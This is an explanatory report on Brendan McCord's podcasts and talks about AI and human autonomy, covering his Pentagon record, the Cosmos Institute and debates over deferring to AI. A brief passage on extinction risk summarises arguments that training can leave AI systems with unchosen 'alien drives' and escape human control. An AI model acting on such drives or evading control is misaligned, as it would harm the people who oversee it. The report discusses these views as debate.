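# Brendan McCord's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI and human flourishing

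## Who Brendan McCord is and where he has spoken about AI

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur, a former submarine officer and a former artificial intelligence official at the US Defense Department. He founded the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that joins philosophy to the development of AI. Since 2024 he has argued on podcasts, at conferences and in debates that discussion of AI neglects the danger that people will lose their autonomy, by which he means the capacity to direct their own lives.

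When McCord began making this argument, two camps dominated the discussion. One worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The other, the accelerationists, wanted AI to be developed as fast as possible. In *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), a podcast interview from Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, he told his host, Caroline Green, that he had started Cosmos partly because he found both camps reductive about what it means to be human.

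McCord trained in engineering and business and came to philosophy in mid-career, so his standing with audiences comes largely from his work before Cosmos. Hosts and event organisers nearly always mention that work when they introduce him, though they describe parts of it quite differently.

### From the Navy to philosophy

In the Oxford interview, McCord traced his career to his mother, a special-needs teacher for 36 years, who raised her three children to value honour, courage and service. By age ten he expected to join the military. After the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he became a submarine officer and spent 610 days underwater, mostly beneath ice. According to CNAS's *Brendan McCord*, a think-tank biography from his Pentagon years, he served on fast attack submarines and deployed twice to the European theatre. He also earned an MBA at Harvard, invested in young technology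 companies at the venture firm Lux Capital, and led a team of machine learning researchers at a start-up.

In a 2019 interview on the podcast Eye on AI, McCord told host Craig Smith how he came to work at the Pentagon. He had heard Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, say the department was at an inflection point on AI, and took it as a call to join. He became head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Silicon Valley office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. He left in early 2019 for Tulco, a holding company that the entrepreneur Thomas Tull ran to modernise slow-moving industries. He stayed involved in public policy as a special government employee at the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up.

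McCord's business record is harder to confirm. *Brendan McCord*, a page by the video publisher Big Think, describes him as the founding chief executive of two AI start-ups acquired for $400 million. *Brendan McCord on Going Big with AI* (2025), a blurb for the podcast Going Big!, gives the sum as "over $400 million". Neither identifies the companies or the buyers, or gives the price of each sale. McCord told Green only that he had sold two companies. The figure may well be right, but it appears in biographies and promotional copy, which often rely on information from the speaker.

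McCord discovered philosophy after the sales and the birth of his second child. In September 2025, he said this had happened four years earlier, which would be about 2021. He had taken one philosophy elective at MIT, but it "didn't stick". The question of what it means to live well drew him in later, and he wanted to settle it before deciding what to do with the rest of his career. He started with Plato and Socrates, and found he got much more from the texts when he read them in a group.

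### The Pentagon claims

Introductions to McCord's talks repeatedly include the claims that he wrote the Pentagon's first AI strategy and founded its first organisation for applied AI.

Sources describe McCord's role in writing the strategy differently. Big Think calls him its "author", and the investor Joe Lonsdale says McCord "authored" it in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, an episode of his podcast American Optimist. Brookings, the Washington think tank, calls him "an author", and Going Big! says he "helped write" it. Official documents don't show which description is right, because the Department of Defense's published summary names no author and the full text is classified. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, reported that Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the strategy in June 2018 and that the summary followed in February 2019.

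McCord has described his role more modestly than his introducers have, at least when asked directly. When Smith asked what it meant that people called him the architect of the strategy, McCord gave a history of military AI research and outlined the document's aims. In describing its origin, he said "we created a strategy".

Some indirect evidence suggests that he was close to the drafting. In July 2018 he briefed the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department. Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*, quotes him as saying that AI could be "an enabling layer across nearly everything", and reports that his list of uses included equipment maintenance, network defense, back-office work and disaster response. Eight months later the same phrase and almost the same list appeared in a general's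 written testimony to Congress, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). The overlap is consistent with his having helped to write the department's language on AI, but it doesn't show that he wrote it alone, and both men may have been working from a common departmental text.

The organisation in the second claim is the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, which the department set up to move AI out of research and into use. Several people have a share in its founding:

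- The Defense Innovation Board proposed a central, well-resourced body for applied AI in October 2016, according to GovAI's *JAIC*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance.
- Patrick Shanahan created the centre by a memo of 27 June 2018 and placed it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, as Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported.
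- Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who gave the testimony mentioned above, became its first director around the start of 2019.

McCord was involved mostly between the memo and the general's arrival, when he was the official who explained the centre in public. At the July briefing, the department's own news service gave his title as head of machine learning at the innovation unit and did not mention him founding anything. By the autumn, when he spoke at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, the trade press was calling him the centre's "chief architect". FedScoop's *Leadership offers a few clues on how the Pentagon's new Joint AI* put the title in quotation marks, and Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon's New AI Center* did not. He told FedScoop that the centre had about 40 people on loan from around the department. A team had already built a prototype for search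 and damage assessment during Hurricane Florence, which he called "a very humble first start".

Contemporary sources therefore support calling McCord the "chief architect". "Founder", the word Brookings uses, is defensible only in a loose sense, because other people had the authority to create the centre and the job of running it. The JAIC was the first body responsible for applied AI across the whole department, so "first" is accurate if that is what "organisation" means. However, Project Maven, which used AI to analyse surveillance video, was already under way when the memo appeared, and Jack Shanahan had directed it for two years before he took over the JAIC. McCord had helped to manage Google's share of the work on Maven, from which Google withdrew after its employees objected.

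In the Oxford interview, McCord did not mention the strategy or the JAIC. He said his military service came from a sense of duty he had picked up in childhood, and that philosophy later helped him reason about where to direct it. His later case for autonomy does not depend on inside knowledge of military AI, so an inflated credit on a podcast page does not weaken it, though the credit does affect how much listeners defer to him before he has made the case.

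### Cosmos and its three principles

McCord was already appearing as the founder of Cosmos in March 2024, and the institute launched publicly that September. Wiggers (2024) described its first grant programme and research plans in the TechCrunch report *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, launches*. The largest of these plans was the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at Oxford, which Cosmos funds, as Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024) noted. The Cosmos Institute said in its launch post that the lab, led by the philosopher Philipp Koralus, would turn philosophical principles of human flourishing into open-source software. The institute also set out to train what McCord calls philosopher-builders, technologists who ask what a technology is for as well as how to make it.

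Three principles organise the work. Lonsdale's episode summary pairs each with a thinker:

- **Reason**, with John Stuart Mill: AI should help people to argue, question and correct their errors. Cosmos now calls this truth-seeking.
- **Decentralisation**, with Alexis de Tocqueville: power and decisions should stay spread among many people and institutions and not collect at a centre.
- **Autonomy**, with Aristotle: people should develop and keep the ability to deliberate about their own ends and act on them.

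The Cosmos Institute's *AI is remaking the institutions of a free society* uses the newer wording and invites applications from builders who aim to serve the three principles. Mill's role is clearest in the Oxford seminar Cosmos runs for graduate students in philosophy and computer science. McCord told Green that the class reads Mill on how societies correct collective error and then hears from someone who works on collective intelligence at an AI company.

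The 2019 interview with Smith may surprise anyone who knows only McCord's later talks. In it, he wanted the federal government to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over five years, perhaps a hundred billion. When Smith asked whether a central authority should allocate the money, McCord agreed that a single structure would manage it most coherently, with other agencies carrying out the spending. Some of his later outlook already appears in the interview. He described the Pentagon strategy as a common foundation on which decentralised projects could flourish, wanted students and small firms to get computing power through market-style credits, and thought the country was further behind on economic competitiveness and "the future of democracy" than on defence. He was not yet talking about individuals' capacity to decide for themselves.

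### Where he has spoken, and to whom

His appearances since 2024 are mostly long podcast interviews, with little written record. The Oxford interview has a full transcript. Bi (2025) put the text of another long conversation online in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, but only paying subscribers can read past the opening. For most of the others, the only text available is promotional. Infinite Loops' *Brendan McCord* (2024) consists of topic headings and a list of books. A heading such as "The Religious Nature of the E/Acc Movement" shows that accelerationism came up, but not what McCord said about it. McCord also spoke at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which supports work on emerging technologies. The public record of that talk, *Human Autonomy in the Age of AI @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, is a video and its title.

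His most prominent recent appearance was a conversation at Oxford with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, before more than 400 people. It followed a lecture by Clark, HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026). *Brendan McCord*, a speaker page from Oxford's Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, also lists him for an event on the legacy of 1776.

| Date | Appearance | Form, and any accompanying text |
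|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Eye on AI, with Smith | Podcast; transcript |
| 28 March 2024 | Infinite Loops | Podcast; topic and book lists |
| Spring 2024, apparently | Skidmore College | Debate |
| Late 2024 | McCord at Foresight's Vision Weekend US | Recorded talk; title only |
| December 2024 | American Optimist, with Lonsdale | Podcast; summary and chapter list |
| Early 2025 | ARC conference | Talk |
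| 26 May 2025 | Going Big!, with Kevin Gentry | Podcast; summary |
| 5 September 2025 | Interview with Bi | Video interview; transcript, mostly paywalled |
| September 2025 (recorded) | Accelerating AI Ethics, Oxford, by McCord and Green | Podcast; full transcript |
| 20 May 2026 | Conversation with Jack Clark at HAI Lab | Recording; abstract of Clark's lecture |
| Date unconfirmed | Lyceum Project, Athens | Talk |
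| Date unconfirmed | Big Think | Two videos |
| Date unconfirmed | BigDeal | Podcast |
| Date unconfirmed | "Unfinished Revolutions", Oxford, at the Schwarzman Centre | Live event; speaker biography |

Many of McCord's interviewers have a stake in Cosmos. Johnathan Bi tells his audience at the outset that he and McCord run it together. He also introduces McCord's subject as "the real danger of AI that no one is talking about", which is stronger than anything McCord said to Green, when he called autonomy "one of the big concerns". Big Think appears to have made its two videos in partnership with Cosmos.

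McCord's ties to Oxford are financial. Green's institute houses the lab that Cosmos supports, and Koralus, who runs the lab and introduced Clark's lecture, holds a chair named after McCord. In the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, McCord speaks of "our" founding support for the lab and endowment of the professorship. Green said during the interview that McCord had put in his own money, which she called "very inspirational". Her questions drew out his views at length, and she agreed with most of what he said. Clark was one of Cosmos's founding fellows, and his lecture was the annual Cosmos lecture, although he may look more independent because his company builds the kind of system McCord worries about.

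Lonsdale has no such declared tie, but his summary has its own slant. In his own words, he describes Cosmos as equipping technologists with "pro-liberty values" and warns that AI's builders lack grounding in "Western Civilization". McCord draws on liberal thinkers and on what he calls the Western tradition, but in the Oxford interview he presented that tradition as a set of rival models of the good life, including Homer's hero, Socrates' contemplation and biblical devotion.

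## Human autonomy and the danger of letting AI decide

McCord gave his fullest definition of autonomy in Athens at the Lyceum Project, a Stanford and Oxford collaboration that met at the site of Aristotle's school. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he defined autonomy as "the state of being free in one's mind and in one's actions". He divided it into inner freedom, which a person must develop, and independence from outside coercion, which other people and governments must respect.

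McCord worries mostly about AI's effect on inner freedom. Nobody forces people to ask a chatbot how to live, and in the Oxford interview he said they would become like chess pieces "voluntarily". A political theory that rules out only coercion gives no reason to object to that. McCord therefore wants to add Aristotle's ideas to liberalism, because Aristotle explains what people should do with their freedom, and so what they lose by living passively.

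McCord also distinguished autonomy from agency on Codie Sanchez's podcast BigDeal, according to Summify's *AI Expert*, a machine-written summary of the episode whose wording may not be his. Agency is effectiveness in reaching given ends. Autonomy is the ability to deliberate about those ends, choose them and make sure they are one's own. An employee who uses AI to win a promotion sooner has gained agency, but deciding whether the promotion is worth wanting takes autonomy. AI could therefore make people more effective but less self-directed.

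### The argument

In the interview with Green, McCord's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The things that matter most in a life, such as love, family, creative work and wisdom, come only through a person's own striving.
2. The capacity for self-direction weakens if people don't use it.
3. AI tempts people more than any earlier technology to hand over their decisions, including decisions about what to aim for.
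4. People who give in will flourish less, and free societies, which depend on self-directing citizens, will lose the ability to govern themselves.

The claim about striving is hard to dispute. In Athens, McCord described the highest goods as activities that exercise people's social, rational, poetic and bodily powers, and no tool can perform those activities for someone. But this doesn't show that people must also choose for themselves what to strive for. For example, a couple whose parents arranged their marriage still have to build it themselves.

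In an excerpt from the Bi interview, printed in the Cosmos Institute's *Philosophical Field Notes*, McCord imagined an "Omniscient Autocomplete" that could tell people whom to marry and always be right. He said that letting an external agent settle the matter would still be "one thought too many". The phrase comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who applied it to a man who saves his wife from danger only after checking that morality permits him to favour her. It fits McCord's example awkwardly, because Williams was objecting to too much deliberation and McCord was worried about too little.

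McCord gave a better reason in the Cosmos Institute's *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age*, a collection of his answers to readers. Turner Halle had asked what made Cosmos's values more than "a well-packaged preference". McCord replied that a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can endorse it, and that endorsing anything takes autonomy. Even utilitarians, who judge actions by total welfare, have to use their own judgment to adopt utilitarianism, he said. He admitted hard cases, such as the Ash'ari tradition in Islamic theology, which holds that an act is right because God commands it.

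This gives autonomy a special standing, but perhaps only at the moment of commitment. Someone might think carefully, conclude that an AI system judges better than they do, and follow it from then on, much as a monk takes a vow of obedience. McCord could naturally reply that such a person would gradually lose the ability to reconsider, but that reply depends on the claim about disuse.

### Does self-direction weaken with disuse?

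McCord compares moral deliberation to a muscle that atrophies, and he worries about losing practice at deliberating about ends. Losing some other skills bothers him less. He told Green that he is a bad navigator and isn't much troubled by it, because finding the way is only a means.

McCord spoke with Jack Clark of Anthropic at Oxford in May 2026. In the transcript, published by the Cosmos Institute, McCord asks whether Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, makes people better thinkers "when Claude is not in the room". Clark had no measurement of this, but he described a project in which a version of Claude interviewed 80,000 Anthropic subscribers about their hopes and fears for AI. He thought the conversations must have had some effect on the subscribers, but said the company hadn't measured it.

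Other researchers have measured how people perform without AI after using it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, and some without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when all the students later sat an exam unaided, those who had used it scored 17% lower than the no-AI group. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

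The Turkish students were still learning the skill, while McCord fears that people will lose a capacity they already have. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that fear. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

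These results make the muscle comparison more plausible, but they concern learning and skill at fixed tasks, not how people choose which goals to pursue. That choice would be much harder to study, because there is no agreed measure of a well-chosen career or marriage comparable to the number of growths a doctor finds. McCord would not accept reported satisfaction as a substitute, because he thinks AI systems may shape the preferences they then satisfy.

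### How far people already defer

McCord's favourite example of deference to AI is the "Claude Boys". His Cosmos Institute essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* traces the name to a late-2024 post on X about high-school students who consulted Claude on everything. He acknowledges that the post was a joke, but says that hundreds of people online then "genuinely performed this identity" and created websites such as claudeboys.ai. He gives no source for the number, and performing an identity online is not the same as obeying a chatbot all day.

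The joke was also borrowed from an earlier story. According to a caption in the copy of *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* on the forum LessWrong, the X post showed a Reddit thread. In July 2023, a Reddit user who claimed to be a teacher had written about "coin boys" who never went without a quarter and kept tossing it, according to Sportskeeda's *What is the viral 'coin boys' story on Reddit?* They too lived and died by their coin. The Claude text follows this story so closely that it is almost certainly a parody. The original may be fiction as well, because the same account had claimed several other professions in the preceding weeks, according to Know Your Meme.

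McCord's story has become more specific with retelling. He told Green that the meme was "meant to be a joke", though people then adopted the persona in earnest. By the time he spoke to Clark, the story was about "a group of 13-year-old boys" who had started it as a parody and ended up doing whatever Claude told them. He has cited no evidence that this group existed. One LessWrong reader who agreed with the essay thought he should have written about teenagers' overreliance on AI in general, which would have been easier to support.

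The BigDeal summary mentions a better example, a librarian who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, as ChatGPT's "meat avatar", with the chatbot answering all policy questions. Bi opened his interview with another, a friend who spends hours a day with ChatGPT and asks it where to eat and what to text women on dating apps. Bi said the friend was one of the smartest people he knew, and that the advice was getting good. These anecdotes make it believable that capable adults would choose to defer to AI in this way, though two cases can't show how common it is.

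McCord also says that AI mediates 20% of waking human life. He told Green this, and the figure also appears in the BigDeal summary and in *The Artificial Spectator*, his Cosmos Institute essay on Adam Smith. None of the three gives a source. For someone awake 16 hours a day, 20% is a little over three hours, which is far too high for the time the average person worldwide spends with chatbots. It is more believable as a figure for screen time, and an article McCord wrote for *The Spectator* does include smartphones in the count. Software that ranks posts or suggests routes certainly influences people. But scrolling through a feed is different from asking a machine what to do with one's life, so the figure is little evidence of how much deliberation people have given up.

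### From a restaurant to a father

McCord told Green that deference to AI escalates. People start by asking it innocuous questions and end up asking it to interpret their emotions or simply tell them what to do.

Someone who asks an AI system where to eat already knows what they want, a good meal nearby at a reasonable price, and the system finds a way to get it. Bi said ChatGPT already chose better restaurants than his friend could find for himself. The friend may get worse at finding restaurants, but by McCord's own standard this is like being a poor navigator. The friend's agency has grown and his autonomy is more or less intact.

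Next, a friend writes, hurt that the user has cancelled a visit. The user could draft a reply and ask the system whether it sounds cold, or paste in the message and ask what to say. If they ask what to say, the system has to decide, at least implicitly, whether the user is sorry, how much they owe this friend, and whether the friendship is worth an awkward conversation. The user asked for help with wording but also handed over a decision about what kind of friend to be. McCord thinks the danger starts around here, with "complex" social situations, though he has some sympathy for teenagers who want an oracle to handle them.

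Clark had made the last and weightiest of these requests himself. He told McCord that he has a tense relationship with his father and has written about it at length. He gave that writing to Claude and asked what to do. Claude told him to go and see his father and to stop discussing the relationship with a chatbot. Clark thought this was good advice, but that he could judge it only because he had already grappled with the question alone. He worries about people who don't keep a diary or do similar writing, who discover who they are only in conversation with an AI system, and who therefore have no opinion of their own to compare with its advice.

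Clark's story complicates the idea of escalation. He asked the AI a more serious question than Bi's friend did, yet he seems to have given up less autonomy, because he used the answer to test a view he already had. The seriousness of the subject is a poor guide to whether someone is deferring. It matters more whether they had started to think before they asked, and whether they could have rejected the answer.

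### The case for deference

McCord told Green that "very serious philosophers", especially effective altruists, would argue that people should outsource moral judgment to AI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. McCord gives little evidence that they would argue for outsourcing moral judgment. The one effective altruist he quotes in the Claude Boys essay is the philosopher Will MacAskill, who wrote that "we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like". Someone could accept this statement about human ignorance without wanting a machine to take over. McCord introduces the arguments for outsourcing as ones that a proponent "might make".

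He does make the arguments well, though. They start from what forecasters call the outside view, which means relying on the record of similar cases instead of one's own hunches. Engineers use past failure rates to design safer systems, and insurers price policies on statistics. If this works in engineering and insurance, it might work for moral decisions, where people have known weaknesses. They care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, and they discount the future. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes. They fail to coordinate on problems like pandemics that no one can solve alone, and they often fail to get what they want for themselves.

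Suppose an AI system makes fewer such mistakes. A person who ignores it and chooses badly may harm others, who gain nothing from that person's independence. McCord put this to Clark as devil's advocate, arguing for "total deference". If the system knows more and handles uncertainty better, he asked, isn't deferring to it a moral obligation and thinking for oneself a kind of negligence?

Clark answered by asking what people would be doing with "the gift of life" if they turned themselves into automatons. He said people learn more from mistakes than from achievements, and wondered whether someone who avoided every mistake by following an AI system would still be a person. He granted that deference might have effects that seem morally good for the world as a whole, but thought it failed to show other people basic respect. He did not dispute that the system might choose better, but said that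 choosing well isn't all that matters, a claim that a committed believer in deference would deny.

McCord himself takes the same position, though he told Green that some free people will make "heartbreakingly bad and tragic decisions". He said society can soften some of the consequences, but protecting people from all of them would require an unacceptable degree of paternalism. This concession strengthens his position, because evidence that people choose badly does not refute it.

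His essay also argues that the case for deferring to AI undermines itself. If people have almost no idea what the best future looks like, they can't be confident that maximising expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability, is the right rule to give a machine. This is a good argument against a system built on that rule, but a weaker one against someone who wants to defer to AI because they are unsure which rule is right.

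### The reply from Adam Smith

McCord's most developed reply draws on Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which explains that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They build up this imagined observer over years of dealing with others, and with practice it becomes a habit that guides them in new situations. In The Artificial Spectator, McCord argues that deferring to AI moves the spectator outside the person, who then asks what ChatGPT says instead of what a fair observer would think. He likens this to sending someone else to the gym in the hope of getting stronger.

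McCord also uses Smith to answer particular arguments for deference. Smith thought people learn to care about anyone by caring for their own family, before they extend that concern to strangers, whereas defenders of deference see caring more for one's family as a bias. McCord answers their call for AI to coordinate society with Smith's "man of system", who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that each person has their own "principle of motion".

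Smith's account explains well why someone who never judges for themselves would judge badly, but it doesn't rule out advice. Smith's spectator develops from other people's reactions, and people have always consulted friends, priests and books without losing their consciences. An AI system could be another source of advice, as it seems to have been for Clark.

One of McCord's own examples raises a harder problem. He writes that a judge who leaves sentencing to predictive algorithms "abandons the struggle" that builds judicial wisdom. But the defendant has an interest in a just sentence and very little in the judge's moral growth. If the algorithm sentenced more fairly, the judge's development would be a poor reason to refuse it. McCord could answer that defendants are owed a human judgment, or that courts need wise judges for cases no algorithm has seen, but these are different arguments from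 the one about self-development. His argument is much stronger for decisions that mainly affect the person making them.

McCord also relies on Smith to extend his argument from individuals to society. Without people who have learned to judge for themselves, he told Green, a country ends up with bureaucracy, because rules must tell everyone what to do, or with opportunism, because people exploit whatever the rules allow. In his answers to readers, he noted that about 80% of free American workers were self-employed at the founding and about 10% are now, and said that "something atrophied" as a result. That comparison may weaken his argument, because American self-government survived the change and far more people gained the vote while it was happening. Free institutions can evidently outlast a large loss of one kind of independence, though deference to AI might weaken independence more than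 working for an employer does. Whether that deference would also lead to Tocqueville's soft despotism depends on who controls the AI systems.

### Children, limits and better questions

McCord and Clark are both most cautious about children. When a tutor asked McCord's young daughter whether her father or an AI was right if they disagreed, she immediately answered "AI". She was stumped when asked about two AIs that disagreed. McCord's rule at home is to use AI for factual questions and keep moral ones for conversation. AI can often explain why the ocean is salty better than he can, but if his four-year-old asks why one can't take a toy from a friend who has two, he would rather fumble through an answer himself, because he thinks the effort teaches both of them. Clark wants his children to have a serious pursuit that doesn't involve technology, such as reading, an instrument or a sport, so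 that they form their own opinions before they encounter an AI's.

Clark suggested that AI systems might tell adults when to stop, as Nintendo and Netflix do. If someone kept bringing up the same troubled relationship, a system could encourage them to talk to the person concerned. He called the question of where to draw that line "deeply frightening", because it pits paternalism against people's right to run their own lives. He had no answer beyond saying that Anthropic shares data and wants outsiders to help test different interventions. McCord's position is no easier, because a system that refuses to decide for people who want it to is overriding their choice for the sake of their autonomy.

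McCord prefers a design that Philipp Koralus, who directs the HAI Lab, calls the "inquiry complex". Koralus thinks that questions direct reasoning, and that people go wrong by asking shallow ones or stopping too soon. The system would therefore help users find the questions that their first one depends on, and would raise counterarguments. McCord contrasts this with nudging, which steers everyone towards the same result, and thinks the inquiry complex could rival the Oxford tutorial as training. If a user wanted to know whether to visit an estranged father, the system might ask what they hope the visit would change, or what they would regret if it never happened.

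The Turkish experiment is somewhat encouraging because the version with hints avoided the harm the plain chatbot caused. But those students had to use the version they were given. McCord says that people turn to AI because "thinking is hard", and a tired user can always switch to a chatbot that simply answers. A system that picks the questions also has some influence over the conclusion, which a user may find harder to notice than a direct instruction.

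## Extinction risk, regulation and the concentration of power

McCord spends much of his public talks arguing against better-known views of AI that compete with his warning about autonomy. McCord (2025), in *Transcript of A $1 Trillion AI revolution Is Coming*, told the ARC conference that the next five years would decide whether AI serves freedom or control. He expected spending on computing power for AI to pass a trillion dollars by the early 2030s, and thought that universities, technology companies and think tanks were failing to produce people fit to direct it. He said this failure had left the field to "four fundamentally flawed responses", from doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and the Chinese state.

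McCord gave the doomsayers and accelerationists only a few lines each at ARC. The Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, an essay he wrote before the institute launched, treats both groups at greater length and more fairly.

### Doomsayers

According to McCord, the doomsayers prophesy that AI "will destroy us all" and want to "hit the pause button". He objects mainly to the pause, because he thinks it would need central control over society, which would sacrifice progress and invite tyranny. In the essay he also attacks their reasoning, saying that effective altruists multiply a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss and get an infinite loss, so preventing doom outweighs everything else.

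People who expect catastrophe usually argue more simply. On the podcast The Last Invention, Connor Leahy asked why, if you make something smarter than yourself and don't control it, you would "expect this to go well". *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025) outlines Nate Soares's similar argument that developers grow AI systems more than they craft them, so training can leave a system with "alien drives" that nobody chose. Leahy and Soares both want a global halt, according to Metacast's *The AI Doomers* (2025).

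McCord therefore describes their remedy correctly, and a worldwide halt would need someone powerful enough to enforce it. His account of their reasoning is less accurate. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, puts the chance of doom at one in two, and nobody who believes that needs an argument from infinite loss to find it urgent. A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute essay could not remember anyone making that argument, and McCord quotes no one who does. The same reader said McCord had ignored how optimistic the founders of AI safety were about technology. This is partly unfair, because McCord does describe their hopes of overcoming suffering and death.

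Some of the people McCord criticises share his fear of central power. Malo Bourgon, who spends much of his time on existential risk, told Clearer Thinking that he also had "a certain concentration of power concern". He said that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful.

McCord also thinks a halt couldn't work. In *Will AI Enhance Human Freedom and Happiness?*, a debate with Trout at Skidmore College, he said that halting AI, like halting democracy, would be "as impossible as it would be unwise". The comparison is weak because democracy spread through the convictions of millions of people, whereas advanced AI depends, by McCord's own account, on the largest infrastructure project in history. Governments can find and close data centres much more easily than they can change people's convictions.

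### Accelerationists

McCord objects to the accelerationists on moral grounds. He told the ARC audience that they treat AI development as an end in itself and people as its instruments, reducing human dignity to "a variable in a thermodynamic equation". He agrees with them on much else, including that the future is open and that markets and science produced most of modern prosperity.

Accelerationists have a better argument than this suggests. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, says that Verdon, a physicist, started the movement to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements". Verdon, under his pseudonym Beff Jezos, and the investor Reid Hoffman appear in The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025). According to the episode's summary, accelerationists think AI adds some risks but lowers humanity's total risk, presumably by helping with dangers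 such as pandemics. If that's right, slowing AI down is the more dangerous choice. Lonsdale, in *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*, reports the venture capitalist's more everyday argument that AI could reduce drudgery and leave more time for art, music and relationships. McCord also quotes Andreessen's description of markets as "a discovery machine".

McCord's description fits accelerationists who see people as products of physical laws and accept that humanity may have to give way to machines. It doesn't fit Andreessen, who argues for AI because of what people would gain from it. McCord treated these two views as one at ARC. In the essay he separates them, though he still thinks Andreessen sacrifices individual judgment to a militant movement.

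### Regulators and China

McCord devoted one sentence of his list to regulators, who he said "answer every challenge with rules that stifle both innovation and freedom". Earlier in the talk, he warned that governments from Brussels to California to Texas were "rushing to impose top-down controls".

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recommends no policies, but it describes the problem regulators face because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable". A regulator can therefore admit that early rules will be partly wrong and still think them less harmful than waiting.

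McCord's description fits this group worst. The EU did pass a broad AI law in 2024, so the trend he described had some basis. But a year after his talk, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning them into law. Supporters of regulation complain of a rush toward growth instead. The host of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* sat on a Canadian government task force on AI strategy, where only four of the thirty members focused on safety and everyone else "was there to talk growth".

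McCord calls China "a perfect police state in which dissent is anticipated and crushed", and uses it to show how AI can help a government that wants control. "Perfect" is an exaggeration, but few of his opponents would defend automated repression. He most fears a kind of control that doesn't need police, so China is also an odd example for him to use.

### From tools to soft despotism

In Athens, McCord said his "main fear" was soft despotism, Tocqueville's term for a mild central power that relieves people of the trouble of thinking and so makes them dependent. He called hard despotism the greatest evil of the twentieth century and asked whether soft despotism would be the defining threat of the twenty-first.

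McCord starts with Aristotle's view that a good life depends on tools, since people need them to get food and shelter before they can do much else. But this dependence makes people vulnerable, because a tool that does something for them can leave them worse at doing it themselves. His examples are writing, which Plato thought weakened the memory, and the automatic toilet flusher, which "removes the tiniest act of virtue". He thinks traditions helped earlier societies manage these losses. AI is harder to manage because it talks and seems to think, so people forget that it is a tool and stop asking what it is for.

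McCord then has to show how dependence on tools becomes dependence on their suppliers, which he explained better at Skidmore. He worried there about recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, because "just a few companies" make the ones that direct the attention of billions. The last step in the argument is Tocqueville's claim that people welcome a central power that offers to spare them effort, and gradually lose the ability to do without it.

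The argument is weakest where it moves from dependence on AI to dependence on central suppliers. Someone who can't work without AI can still change from one company's system to another's. McCord could reply that the systems are too alike for switching to matter. When a student at Skidmore asked how a model trained on billions of documents could flatten opinion, he said that almost every system would criticise capitalism at length and make excuses for communism. His opponent, Bernhardt Trout, a chemical engineer at MIT, suggested that flattening happens because training fits a model to the whole collection, so the hundred best documents "just get smeared out". McCord reported no systematic test, and the models have changed a great deal since.

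Even if McCord was right about the models, similar opinions don't amount to a central power. Tocqueville's despot is a state, which makes laws, and citizens can't opt out of it the way they can cancel a chatbot subscription. For AI to produce soft despotism, governments would have to control it or govern through it, and McCord doesn't explain how reliance on chatbots would lead to that. He offers China as one possible future, but the Chinese state didn't get its power from its citizens' reliance on convenient tools.

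### The Berlin example

McCord offered some evidence that habits formed under one system affect how much control people will accept. He told the Skidmore audience about a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who had studied how older people from East and West Berlin responded to official guidance during COVID lockdowns. Those from the East were "much more compliant", he said. He feared that people made passive by AI would likewise accept more control.

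The researcher was almost certainly Katrin Schmelz, a behavioural economist who grew up in East Germany next to the border fortifications. She is at Santa Fe, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Katrin Schmelz*. For *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020), she surveyed 4,799 people across Germany in spring 2020. She asked how far they agreed to follow five measures, such as limiting contacts or using a contact-tracing app, if the government only recommended them and if it enforced them. She calls it control aversion when people agreed less under enforcement. Among those born before 1970, East Germans were less control-averse than West Germans on every measure except masks.

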